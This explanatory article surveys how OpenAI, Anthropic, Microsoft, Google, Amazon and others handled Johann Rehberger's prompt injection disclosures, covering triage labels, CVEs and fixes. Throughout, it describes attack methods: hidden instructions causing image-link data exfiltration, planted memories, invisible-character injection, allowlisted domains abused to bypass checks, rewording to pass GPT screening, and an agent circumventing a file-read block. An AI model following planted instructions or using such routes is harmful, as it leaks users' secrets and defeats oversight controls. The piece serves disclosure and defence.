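# How AI companies respond to Embrace The Red's prompt injection reports

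## The blog, the flaw it reports and how disclosure works

Embrace The Red is the computer security blog of Johann Rehberger, who signs his posts as wunderwuzzi. Since 2023 he has used it to publish flaws in AI products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several smaller companies, along with the answers he got when he reported them. Most of the flaws involve prompt injection, in which text that an AI system reads during a task takes control of what the system does. Some companies had a fix ready within two weeks, while others closed the report without changing anything or stopped replying.

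Rehberger came to AI from offensive security, which means attacking an organisation's systems with its permission to find weak points before real attackers do. According to his speaker profile for the 2025 congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, he set up a red team (a standing group of in-house attackers) in Microsoft's Azure Data division, built another at Uber, taught ethical hacking at the University of Washington and wrote the book *Cybersecurity Attacks – Red Team Strategies*. At the time of the congress, he was Red Team Director at the video game company Electronic Arts. His AI research is independent of that job. The blog's oldest post, from December 2018, is about stolen browser cookies. The blog began covering machine learning in 2020 and chatbots in the spring of 2023.

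A typical post is Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, from August 2025. Devin, made by the company Cognition, is a coding agent, an AI system that reads, writes and runs code with some independence. Rehberger starts from Devin's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, to see which tools the agent can use. He then goes through the ways those tools can send a user's passwords and keys to a stranger, with a screenshot for each. He also records an attempt that failed because Cognition had apparently switched off link previews in Slack. After that, he gives recommendations. In a short note near the end, headed "Responsible Disclosure", he writes that he reported the flaws on 6 April 2025, that Cognition acknowledged the report a few days later, and that several questions about a fix went unanswered.

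Nearly every post has such a note, which gives only Rehberger's side. An outsider can check a release date or a vulnerability number against public records, but not what a company wrote in a private ticket.

### Instructions hidden in data

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, works on a single stretch of text called the context window. This text contains the developer's standing instructions, then the user's request, then any web pages, files or emails the surrounding software has fetched. In *How prompt injection attacks work*, an interview that 1P_nick (2026) posted for the password company 1Password, Rehberger said that the model does not distinguish between its instructions and the data it is processing.

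In direct prompt injection, the user types something meant to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim: a third party hides instructions in a web page, file or message, and the AI system reads and follows them as if the user had given them. Jailbreaking, which people often confuse with both, is an attempt to make a model abandon its trained behaviour, for example through role-play.

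Suppose someone has spent the morning asking a chatbot about a medical appointment, and then asks it to summarise a web page about garden sheds. The page's owner has used white text on a white background to tell any AI system reading the page to end its response with a picture, and to put the user's earlier conversation in the picture's web address. The model writes the summary and adds the picture in Markdown, a notation that represents an image as a line of text. To display the picture, the chat window requests the file from the server at that address, which belongs to the page's owner. The request puts the conversation in the server's log even if no picture exists there, and the user doesn't have to click anything for this to happen.

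Sending a user's private data to an attacker is called data exfiltration. Rehberger reported the image version to OpenAI on 9 April 2023 and demonstrated it against ChatGPT that May in *ChatGPT Plugins*. Roman Samoilenko had already found the same leak at the end of March and published it, as Willison (2023) noted in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. Samoilenko's attack required the user to copy text from a malicious site and paste it into the chat. Plugins let ChatGPT fetch web pages by itself, so the attack no longer needed the user's help. By June 2024 Willison, a software developer who has followed Rehberger's work closely on his weblog, could list Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q, Google NotebookLM and GitHub Copilot Chat as further cases.

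### The model and the way out

The garden shed example involved two separate faults. The model treated a sentence on a web page as an instruction, and the application around the model allowed the chat window to load an image from any server. Many of the later disagreements between Rehberger and the companies are about which of these faults a report describes.

Nobody knows how to fix the model's part of the flaw completely. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). But companies have made the attack much harder. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of such attacks against its model Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% succeed on a single attempt and around 5–6% succeed after 100 attempts in which the attacker adapts. An attacker who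 can plant text on many pages or retry freely will care mainly about the second figure. Anthropic itself writes that training, system prompts and classifiers (smaller models that screen text or actions) shape what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it can do. Rehberger makes the same distinction in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, where he calls a model's refusals "suggestions, and not a security boundary". A security boundary is a barrier that the vendor promises will hold against an attacker, so a breach counts as a vulnerability.

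The application is ordinary software, so ordinary repairs work on it. GitHub, for example, stopped Copilot Chat from loading images from untrusted domains. Embrace The Red shows that Google closed the image leak in Colab, a service for writing and running code in a browser, after the report. Planted text could still make the assistant talk like a pirate and offer links of the attacker's choosing, but it could no longer send data out without a click.

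Coding agents can leak data in more ways than a chat window can, since they browse the web and run commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes blocking these routes with a sandbox, a walled-off environment that limits both the files an agent can touch and the servers it can reach. Both limits are needed because an agent with free network access can send away any login key it finds, and an agent with free access to files can break out of the sandbox and regain network access. Another fix is to make the agent ask the user before it acts, so that an attack also has to get past a person. This interrupts the last step of what Rehberger calls the "AI Kill Chain": a prompt injection arrives, the agent becomes a "confused deputy" (a program with legitimate powers that an outsider tricks it into using), and it then calls a tool automatically.

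These repairs can be incomplete. OpenAI's first fix for the image leak, in December 2023, made ChatGPT's web version check each image address with a server before loading it. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger tried 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit. Nine loaded, enough to leak some text one character at a time. The iPhone app did not yet have the check. The email assistant Superhuman had a list of approved image sources, but Willison reported in January 2026 that the list included a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, which stores whatever a request contains. Superhuman treated the problem as urgent and fixed it.

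These restrictions also make an agent less useful. For example, an agent with no internet access cannot download the software libraries that a programming task needs. Willison (2025), reviewing a batch of Rehberger's reports in *The Summer of Johann*, thought that for most of the unfixed flaws, a fix would have made the tool much less useful. So a company may well know how to fix a flaw and decide not to.

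### From report to closing label

The security firm SRLabs describes two opposite ways to handle a newly found flaw. In private arrangements, the company decides whether the public ever learns of it, while in full disclosure, the finder publishes without contacting the company first. Coordinated disclosure is a middle course in which the finder tells the company first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Rehberger's posts usually call this "responsible disclosure", and SRLabs treats the two terms as synonyms. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* says that most vendors and researchers of conventional software have settled into a reasonable routine, but that many of the controversies have no single right answer.

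Disclosure begins with a report to the company. Cognition, for instance, asks for a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, its impact and supporting evidence, and promises to acknowledge receipt within 48 hours. Flaws in language models are hard to reproduce because the same text can work on one run and fail on the next. For his reports on Google's Antigravity, Rehberger created new attack texts that worked reliably and recorded videos of them.

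The vendor then triages the report, making a first judgement of whether it is valid, in scope and serious. If the vendor accepts it, engineers write a fix, and the company may publish an advisory (a notice to customers) or obtain a CVE, a public identifier for a specific software vulnerability. A CVE is most useful for software that people install themselves, since it lets them look up whether their version has the flaw. Some companies also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports under published rules. Publication normally comes last.

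The code editor Cursor went through nearly all of this process in five weeks. According to Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE*, Rehberger reported a data leak on 30 June 2025 and Cursor resolved it on 7 July. Cursor released the fix to users on 29 July, the flaw received a CVE crediting Rehberger, and his post appeared on 4 August. Users waited three weeks for a fix Cursor already had, so the date a company gives for fixing a flaw may not be the date its users receive the fix.

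Other cases skip steps or take them in a different order. *Agentic ProbLLMs*, the slides of a conference talk (Rehberger, 2025), reports that Amazon fixed a flaw in its coding assistant Q Developer on 17 July 2025, 12 days after it was reported, but issued its advisory only on 7 October and never assigned a CVE. Payment can come early, as it did when Tenable (2025), a security company, reported a leak of personal data from Google's Gemini. Google classified the leak as an "Abuse Risk" the next day, filed a bug with the product team three days later, and paid a bounty on the sixth day.

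Reports that do not end in a fix end in a closing label, or in silence. The wording varies between companies, but the labels in Rehberger's notes mostly come down to these:

| Label | The company's position | For the reporter | For users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, resolved | The flaw was real and the product has changed | Credit, and a bounty if the programme pays one | Safe from this attack once they have the new version |
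| Informative, Informational | It has noted the report and sees no flaw to fix | Normally no bounty and no CVE | The behaviour stays, and protection is up to them |
| Out of scope | The programme's rules exclude this kind of report | No bounty, however serious the effect | No way to tell whether a fix will come |
| Known issue | The problem is already on its list | No bounty | Exposed for now, with some prospect of a fix |
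| Intended behaviour | The product works as designed | No bounty | No fix to expect |
| Model safety issue | The model misbehaved, which is a matter for a team outside the security programme | The report leaves the process that leads to CVEs and bounties | A later model may behave better, perhaps without any notice |

Closing a report as "informative" shifts the risk to the customer. Anthropic closed one of Rehberger's reports this way, saying that a disclaimer already warned of the danger. In his slide on the case, Rehberger concludes that customers and developers are "on their own".

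The label a company gives a report is also a poor guide to what its engineers will do next. In November 2025 another researcher, known as p1njc70r, said that Google had flagged a report of image leaks in Antigravity as intended behaviour. About a week later, Willison found that Google's public page for the product listed data exfiltration as a known issue that was ineligible for rewards and that Google was working to fix. Accepting a report doesn't guarantee a fix either. Rehberger reported that Google's Gemini models follow instructions written in characters invisible to people, and Google accepted this as a valid bug in February 2024. Eighteen months later, in Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, he used the same weakness to make Google's coding agent add and run code that nobody had asked for.

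### Publishing without a fix

If a vendor doesn't fix a flaw, Rehberger publishes it anyway after what Willison describes as "a 90 or 120 day period". Ninety days is common in the industry, and VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026) gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw or issue an advisory. The Devin post appeared 123 days after the report. Rehberger usually says that publication lets users "take steps to protect themselves and make informed risk decisions". He also openly aims to put pressure on vendors. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), the page for a series of daily posts that August, gives companies' failure to respond as one reason for the series.

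The deadline matters only while a report is open. Rehberger also publishes once a company has declined to fix something, so a vendor that closes a report as Informative loses the months of confidentiality it would otherwise have had.

Rehberger sometimes withholds the working attack text, or payload. In May 2023 he showed ChatGPT fetching a user's email and sending it to an outside address, but left out the instructions that caused this. He also withheld the payload "for now" in his November 2025 post on Antigravity. He published that post only about a week after the product launched, well before any disclosure deadline could have passed. But Google had licensed the underlying code from Windsurf, to which Rehberger had reported several of the same flaws that May, and Google had already begun listing problems publicly. The Jules post, by contrast, prints its planted text in full. Google had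 asked to see the write-ups before publication, and Rehberger sent them a week ahead, but he had heard nothing back about the status of a fix when he published.

Withholding the payload probably gives less protection than it would for a conventional flaw. Willison noted in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* that ChatGPT's visible replies in the 2023 screenshot already gave a good idea of the hidden instructions. Attack text is also written in plain language, and according to Rehberger's slides, it often works unchanged on different companies' agents.

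## How OpenAI and Anthropic answered

After Rehberger reported the image leak in April 2023, OpenAI took eight months to make a visible change. He had long discussions with the company that month and built more demonstrations during the year. Meanwhile, OpenAI added plugins, web browsing, a tool for running code and, in November, GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share. Rehberger thought each of these features raised the risk.

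For Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents*, Rehberger built a deliberately malicious GPT. It asked players for personal details before a game of tic-tac-toe and used the image leak to send whatever they typed to his server. OpenAI screens GPTs before publication and rejected his first version, which contained words such as "steal" and "malicious", but accepted it after he changed the wording. He reported the problem to OpenAI on 13 November 2023. Two days later the company closed the report as "Not Applicable", a label for issues it doesn't regard as security flaws, and it didn't answer two follow-up questions. He published in December.

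The label has some merit, because a GPT built to cheat people resembles a scam app in an app store, which is a job for moderators. But the data left through the route he had reported in April, which was open in every ChatGPT conversation. He wrote that Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had by then closed it in Bing Chat, Bard and Claude.

### A check that each app had to make

OpenAI released a partial fix in December 2023, the day after Rehberger showed the leak live on a consenting victim. After the fix, ChatGPT's web app sent the address of any image in a reply to an OpenAI service named url_safe. If the service classified the address as unsafe, the app didn't load the image, so the attacker's server received nothing. Rehberger's test with single letters and digits showed that some addresses still got through. He couldn't find out why because OpenAI did not publish the rules. Outsiders could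 have read them if OpenAI had used a content security policy, which is a list of permitted sources that the browser enforces.

A larger weakness was that each app had to request the check from OpenAI's server and act on the result. Apps that didn't, such as the iPhone app, kept loading every image. Embrace The Red recommended moving the whole check to the server, so that every app would benefit at once. Rehberger guessed that OpenAI had avoided this for speed, since ChatGPT shows a reply while the model is still writing it. He also suggested limiting the number of images per reply, which would have made it harder to leak text one character at a time. In 2024, OpenAI's new macOS and Android apps shipped with the same flaw, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

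### Planted memories

By then ChatGPT also had a memory feature, on by default, that stored facts about the user and added them to the context of later conversations. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that outsiders could use a shared Google document or an uploaded image to make ChatGPT save false facts about its user or delete everything it had saved. Web pages could do this too, but less reliably, apparently because OpenAI had quietly strengthened the browsing tool.

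OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, Rehberger objected that the problem was a security vulnerability unrelated to model safety, because the attack altered data in the user's profile and affected every later conversation. OpenAI may have reasoned that a false memory sends no data to anyone, and that ChatGPT let users inspect the change by clicking a "Memory updated" notice.

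In June he sent OpenAI a demonstration that combined the two flaws. A single visit to a malicious page in the macOS app planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to send all later messages and replies to his server, so the leak continued in each new conversation. OpenAI fixed the leak in September 2024, in version 1.2024.247 of the app, and he presented the attack on 20 September at BSides Vancouver Island, a security conference.

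OpenAI's fix stopped the data from being sent out, but websites and documents could still plant memories. Embrace The Red advised users to review their stored memories regularly and delete any they didn't recognise. OpenAI had continued to treat the use of an image to send data out as a security flaw, and the planted memory as a model behaviour issue.

Schwartzman, another researcher, got a similar answer from OpenAI. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (Schwartzman, 2024) showed that text pasted into ChatGPT could make it send facts such as the user's age to an outside server. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by letting ChatGPT open only web addresses that already appeared in the prompt, but Schwartzman found a way around the rule. OpenAI deemed his report not applicable. He then went to MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the CVE system, which found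 the flaw interesting but said it could not issue a CVE for a web application that customers don't control. IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology, told him it could do nothing because OpenAI's terms make users responsible for their inputs and outputs. Researchers who disagree with a vendor about a flaw in a service it runs on its own servers therefore have few options besides going public.

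In October 2024 Rehberger reported several more ways to bypass url_safe. One used a Microsoft cloud storage domain. The check accepted every address on that domain, although anyone can rent space there and read the log of incoming requests. He asked OpenAI to publish its list of trusted domains and let business customers change the settings.

Some of these bypasses still worked when Rehberger published *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* in August 2025. By then ChatGPT had begun adding material from past conversations to its context, so a malicious PDF could also steal some of the user's chat history. He had asked OpenAI about a fix several times over the previous month and received no answer, though he could tell that engineers were working on url_safe because the check was no longer visible from the app. He withheld the attack text. His December 2025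 slides, his last statement on the issue, list the Microsoft domain as fixed. The fix took OpenAI at least ten months and may have consisted of removing one entry from a list.

### Anthropic's disclaimer and Anthropic's CVE

Anthropic's answers varied more from report to report. In October 2024 it released computer use, a beta feature that lets Claude operate a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and running commands. Within days, Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* showed that a web page could get Claude to download and run a program that gave Rehberger remote control of the machine.

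Anthropic closed this report as Informative because its disclaimer already covered the risk. The company also suggested limiting the network addresses from which a customer's API key (the password a program uses to reach Claude) works. That makes a stolen key less useful, but an attacker who controls the machine still controls it. Rehberger's slide on the case is bitter, but his original post was milder. In it, he called the problem a "fundamental design problem" of such agents and credited Anthropic for being open about it. A quick patch is hard to imagine, since the feature was partly meant for downloading and starting programs. Even with the disclaimer, customers still needed to isolate the machine themselves.

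Anthropic responded conventionally to a flaw in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code asked the developer before running a command unless the command was on a list of supposedly harmless ones. Rehberger found the list in the program's code and asked Claude whether anything on it could leak data, and Claude named several commands. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* showed that text planted in a source file could make the agent use them to send a developer's secret keys to a stranger without asking permission. Claude refused Rehberger's first, direct attempts, but a less obvious version worked.

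Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and proposed taking the commands off the list. Anthropic rated its severity as high, at 7.1 out of 10 on the standard CVSS scale. It reported a fix on 6 June, and Rehberger thanked the company for its speed. NIST's public entry, *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, gives the cause as "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands". Most users didn't have to do anything because Claude Code updates itself, and Anthropic later forced the remaining old versions to update. Amazon's coding assistant had the same flaw.

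Both attacks began with planted text that Claude followed. The flaw that leaked a key got the CVE, even though remote control of a whole machine is worse. Claude Code's rule about asking permission explains this better than the severity of the harm does. The rule had a gap that an engineer could close by editing a list, while computer use had no such rule.

### The Files API reversal

In autumn 2025 Anthropic let the part of Claude's chat app that runs code make network requests. The default setting, "Package managers only", was supposed to limit these requests to a few domains that supply software, but it also allowed Anthropic's own API domain. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger showed that instructions hidden in a document could make Claude copy a user's last conversation into a file and upload it to the attacker's account through the Files API, Anthropic's file storage service.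 The upload passed the network check because it went to Anthropic. Each upload could carry 30 megabytes.

He reported this on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for companies. An hour later he was told that the report was "explicitly out of scope" because it concerned a model safety issue. He disagreed because he saw the fault in the default network settings, and he distinguished safety, which protects against accidents, from security, which protects against adversaries.

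By 30 October, Anthropic had told Rehberger that data exfiltration flaws like this one were in scope after all and that it should not have closed his report. He recorded the closure as a "process hiccup". An hour is long enough to compare a report with a list of exclusions, but probably not to reproduce an attack that Rehberger himself had trouble repeating. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* places the reversal after he published his findings. Nobody outside Anthropic can know whether it would have looked again without the publicity.

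The reversal didn't fix the flaw. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work, and two days later the security company PromptArmor used the same flaw to extract files from it. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes how invisible instructions in a Word document made Cowork upload a loan estimate containing parts of social security numbers without asking the user for approval. That attack used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but the researchers also got the stronger Opus 4.5 to leak customer records in another scenario. They described Rehberger's flaw as "acknowledged but not remediated". Anthropic had warned Cowork users to watch for suspicious actions, which PromptArmor thought was unfair to expect of people who aren't programmers.

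Anthropic later issued a fix, but its date is uncertain. On 16 January, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine, the simulated computer in which it runs code. Rentier Digital's personal blog post *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files* dates the update to mid-February and calls the flaw "partially patched". If that date is right, the fix came nearly four months after Rehberger's report.

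At the end of May Anthropic published an overview of how it isolates its products. It included the Files API route among what Willison (2026) called "interesting stories of risks they missed". Anthropic concluded, in Forkast's summary, that approving a domain means approving every function an agent can reach through it. According to InfoQ (2026), all traffic from Cowork's virtual machine to Anthropic now has to carry the login token issued to that machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. Rehberger had recommended essentially this in October, saying the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. However, he had found the flaw in the chat app, and the fix InfoQ describes is in Cowork.

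### The dispute over auto mode

Developers who wanted Claude Code to work unattended used to turn off all its permission requests. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a safer alternative, in which a classifier approves or blocks each action in the developer's place. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the case for the change. Users were approving 97% of permission requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode stopped 89%.

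Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection by running 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode, or against the two other Claude models in the test. But the classifier contributed little to this result, since only about 0.09% of the attacks worked against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off and no classifier. Trajectory Labs had also refined the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so they weren't tailored to the newer ones.

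According to the same announcement, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks to expose the classifier's weak points, and the classifier still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had improved it. Anthropic wrote that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". Cat Wu of Anthropic made a stronger claim about Claude Code at a conference in July, where she said that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", according to Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

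Rehberger published a counterexample on 26 August. In three sets of five trials against Opus 5 in auto mode, he got his own code to run on the developer's machine three, three and four times. He warned that the samples were too small to give a general success rate, but ten successes in 15 attempts were not a fluke. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

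Anthropic closed this report as Informative too. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the company reasoned that auto mode is a convenience feature that uses a best-effort classifier and doesn't guarantee security. Anthropic doesn't expect a classifier to catch a determined attack in which each step looks harmless. It regards operating system isolation and limits on network traffic as the real security boundary. Rehberger accused the company of sending mixed messages because it publicised a 0.00% attack success rate, then treated a working attack as outside what it promises for auto mode.

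The attack does not contradict the test results, because its method was not among the 72 scenarios. It may not count as prompt injection either. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first presented it as prompt injection, but three days later agreed with a reader who had pointed out that Claude never followed any instructions from the attacker. Willison now preferred the term "confused environment attack", because Claude's working environment had turned an ordinary action into a harmful one.

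In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, a discussion among programmers on Hacker News, one commenter argued that the attack would work just as well with manual approval, or on a human without any AI. Anthropic's experiment with the testers partly supports that argument. Another commenter replied that auto mode gives people a false sense of security, which gives them a reason not to use a sandbox.

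The isolation defence is sound engineering. If the agent had been in a sandbox with no login keys, the same attack would have gained very little. Rehberger recommends that setup, and Anthropic had said much the same in its May overview, where it warned that more capable models are better at finding ways around restrictions. So they agree about where the boundary is but disagree about what users were led to believe. Crosley considers Anthropic's reply more honest than a stronger promise would have been, but thinks the company should never have marketed the zero as a property of the product.

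Rehberger has the stronger argument on that point. The August announcement advises developers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but it doesn't advise them to run Claude Code in a sandbox. A developer who relied on it would have learned that some risk remained, but not that Anthropic placed the boundary outside auto mode.

On 1 September Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that approves fewer kinds of action automatically and asks before it first reads files outside the project's folders. Anthropic did not claim in the release notes that either change would have stopped Rehberger's attack. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps on the same plans, and described it as a check under which "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked".

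## How Microsoft, Google, Amazon and smaller companies answered

Rehberger published most of his reports on coding agents in the Month of AI Bugs, a series of 29 posts in August 2025. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists all the posts. Most cover coding agents such as GitHub Copilot, Google Jules, Amazon Q Developer, Devin, Windsurf and Cline, and a few cover chatbots and research tools. On the series page, Rehberger wrote that vendors had already fixed many of the flaws, and that he also wanted to expose unresponsive vendors "to encourage accountability and timely action". He called for faster triage and fixes because attackers were starting to use AI too.

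The series ended with AgentHopper, a demonstration virus that spreads between code projects by hijacking the coding agents that open them. According to Rehberger's slides, a single planted text carried separate instructions for Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q Developer and Amazon's code editor Kiro. By then, the makers of all four had fixed the flaws he reported that let planted text run commands. He also added an approval step so the virus couldn't spread unattended.

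### Microsoft's two fixes for Copilot

Microsoft handled Rehberger's report on GitHub Copilot much like a report on any other software flaw. In agent mode, Copilot could write to a project's files without the developer's approval, including one that controlled whether it had to ask before running commands. Text planted by an attacker could make Copilot turn off these requests and then run the attacker's program.

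Rehberger reported this on 29 June 2025. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, he writes that Microsoft reproduced the attack, asked some questions and told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the issue and would patch it by August. Markus Vervier, of the company Persistent Security, and the researcher Ari Marzuk had also reported it.

MITRE's official CVE record, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), shows that Microsoft reserved the number CVE-2025-53773 ten days after Rehberger's report. Microsoft published the record, which names the affected versions of its Visual Studio 2022 editor, on 12 August. It released the fix the same day, 44 days after the report. Microsoft had told Rehberger that it already knew about the vulnerability, but it still told him which month to expect the fix and released it that month.

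Marzuk wrote on 27 November that he had bypassed the fix and that Microsoft had recently released another, for CVE-2025-64660, according to a post reproduced by Intruder, a company that tracks CVEs. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) lists the second flaw at 8 out of 10 for severity, with no known attacks. Rehberger had told Microsoft that summer that Copilot could write to other sensitive files too, and he thought a developer should approve every file change.

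When a developer runs several agents, an agent that can no longer change its own settings may still be able to change another agent's, as Willison explained in September 2025. The second agent can then change the first agent's settings. A vendor can't fully fix this by locking down its own product.

Microsoft had also fixed flaws that Rehberger found in 2024. One was the image leak in Copilot Chat, which Microsoft "promptly fixed", according to Embrace The Red's *Cline*. GitHub's fix was in place by mid-June that year. In another, planted text could make Microsoft Copilot hide private data in a link as invisible characters, and a user who clicked the link would send the data to the attacker. Microsoft addressed this too, according to Embrace The Red.

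### Amazon's late advisory

Amazon fixed its comparable flaw much faster than Microsoft but took far longer to tell its customers. Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with more than a million downloads, sorted commands into categories and ran the "read-only" ones without asking. One of these could also start other programs, so an attacker could plant text in a source file that made the assistant run anything on the developer's machine. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* dates the report to 4 July 2025, a day earlier than Rehberger's slides do. Amazon released a fix on 17 July. From the changed code, it appeared to Rehberger that Amazon had moved the command to a category that needs approval, much like Anthropic's June fix for Claude Code.

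Amazon then asked Rehberger to hold back his post for four weeks while it arranged a CVE. The day before he published, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, decided that the attack "first requires system compromise" and refused to assign one. Rehberger wrote that he didn't understand what this meant. AWS may have counted a malicious file on the developer's machine as the compromise. If so, the reasoning is weak, because developers routinely download other people's code and ask an assistant to explain it.

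Rehberger also reported that Q Developer followed instructions written in invisible characters. AWS had no public bug bounty, and he had trouble finding where to send the report. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* describes how he wrote to an email address on the product's GitHub page, and Amazon referred him to its HackerOne programme. Amazon's AI products were out of scope there, so he waited several more days for Amazon to add Q Developer. AWS reported the flaw resolved on 8 August and told him it would not issue an advisory or a CVE.

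Amazon issued an advisory on 7 October, nearly twelve weeks after the first fix. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) begins by acknowledging Rehberger's blog posts, so the publicity probably helped prompt it. The advisory covers these two flaws, as well as a data leak fixed on 29 July and a Kiro flaw fixed on 1 August. It gives the version numbers that users need and thanks Embrace The Red. It also plays down the risk, noting that the attacks on Q Developer "require an open chat session and intentional access to a malicious file". Kiro's new approval step applies only in Supervised mode, so developers who let Kiro work on its own don't get it.

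Anyone who had updated Q Developer in July was already safe from the command flaw. The missing CVE matters to those who hadn't, particularly companies that delay updates until they have a reason to install them. Such companies often use scanners that compare their software with databases of CVEs. GitLab, for instance, offers to detect a later flaw in Cline by its CVE number. These scanners can miss a flaw that has no CVE number, and then someone has to find the vendor's bulletin and check the versions by hand. Amazon's customers had no bulletin from 17 July until Rehberger's post in August. During that time, an attacker could have compared the old and new code, as Rehberger did.

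AWS has given CVEs to other flaws in the same product. In July 2025, while it was still considering Rehberger's report, AWS (2025) assigned one after an intruder slipped malicious code into an official release of the Q Developer extension. In June 2026 it assigned two more. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) explains that the first flaw meant commands in a malicious project's configuration files could run when a developer opened the project. AWS pointed out that the developer had to trust the project first. Wiz, the security company that reported the flaw, answered that developers had no separate chance to approve the outside tools the project started, according to The Hacker News (2026).

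That attack also began with someone else's files on the developer's machine, so AWS evidently doesn't refuse a CVE for that reason. In the 2026 flaw, the software ran the commands by itself, whereas in 2025 the model had to read the planted text and act on it. But Amazon's 2025 fix was also an ordinary software change, to a list of commands, and users needed to know about it just as much.

Amazon had been less cautious about changing what users see. In January 2024, it fixed a leak in Amazon Q for Business by stopping the assistant from showing any links, according to Willison (2024).

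### Google's known issues

A weakness in Google's models became more serious while Rehberger's report on it was open. When Google accepted the report in February 2024, its models weren't very good at following instructions written in invisible text. According to Embrace The Red, Gemini 2.5 followed them frequently, and in November 2025 Rehberger found Gemini 3 "exceptional at it". His slides from that December state that Google still hadn't addressed the problem in the model or in its API, the interface other software uses to access the model. The security company FireTail found the same weakness in Gemini, according to BeyondMachines' *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII Smuggling prompt injection vulnerability*.

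OpenAI was the only vendor Rehberger knew of that had dealt with invisible text at that level. As far as he knew, Anthropic didn't intend to, which left the job to companies that build on Claude, such as Amazon. He had advised Amazon to remove the characters before they reached the model. Google makes both the model and many of the products built on it, so it could have filtered out the characters in either place.

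Developers can assign a task to Jules, Google's coding agent, by tagging an issue (a public note about a bug or a request) on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Jules then copies the issue's text, including any characters the developer can't see. Rehberger reported this on 26 May 2025. When he tried the tagging feature on 15 August, after Jules had left its test phase, it still passed on the hidden text. Jules also had unrestricted internet access, as Willison noted, so a hijacked agent could send data anywhere. Rehberger advised developers not to give Jules private code or login keys. In his December slides, he still listed it among the agents in which planted text can run commands.

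Google's code editor Antigravity is based on technology licensed from Windsurf for about $2.4 billion. In his November 2025 post on Embrace The Red, Rehberger described five flaws in Antigravity, some of them carried over from Windsurf, and guessed that Google's security team had been "caught a bit off guard". He thought the flaws were relatively simple to fix and suggested that developers use other editors in the meantime, including Google's Gemini CLI.

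On Hacker News, Willison quoted Google's known-issues page, where the company admitted that the agent is careful with sensitive files but "there's no enforcement". Google also acknowledged on the page that planted text could make the agent run malicious commands. Neither problem qualified for a reward, in keeping with a rule that Google (2023) had published two years earlier for all its AI products.

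Such a list is reasonable, since Google was more candid there than most vendors are and a company can't pay every person who finds the same hole. But the list also removes much of the incentive to report. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* showed how a web page with instructions in tiny print could make Antigravity steal a developer's login keys. The agent got around a block on reading the file that held the keys, and Antigravity's permitted websites included one where anybody can log incoming requests. According to a copy of the article on Hacking Blog, PromptArmor published this without reporting it to Google first because Google already knew about the risk. Google could easily remove such a site from its permitted websites, and it would have lost nothing by hearing about the problem privately.

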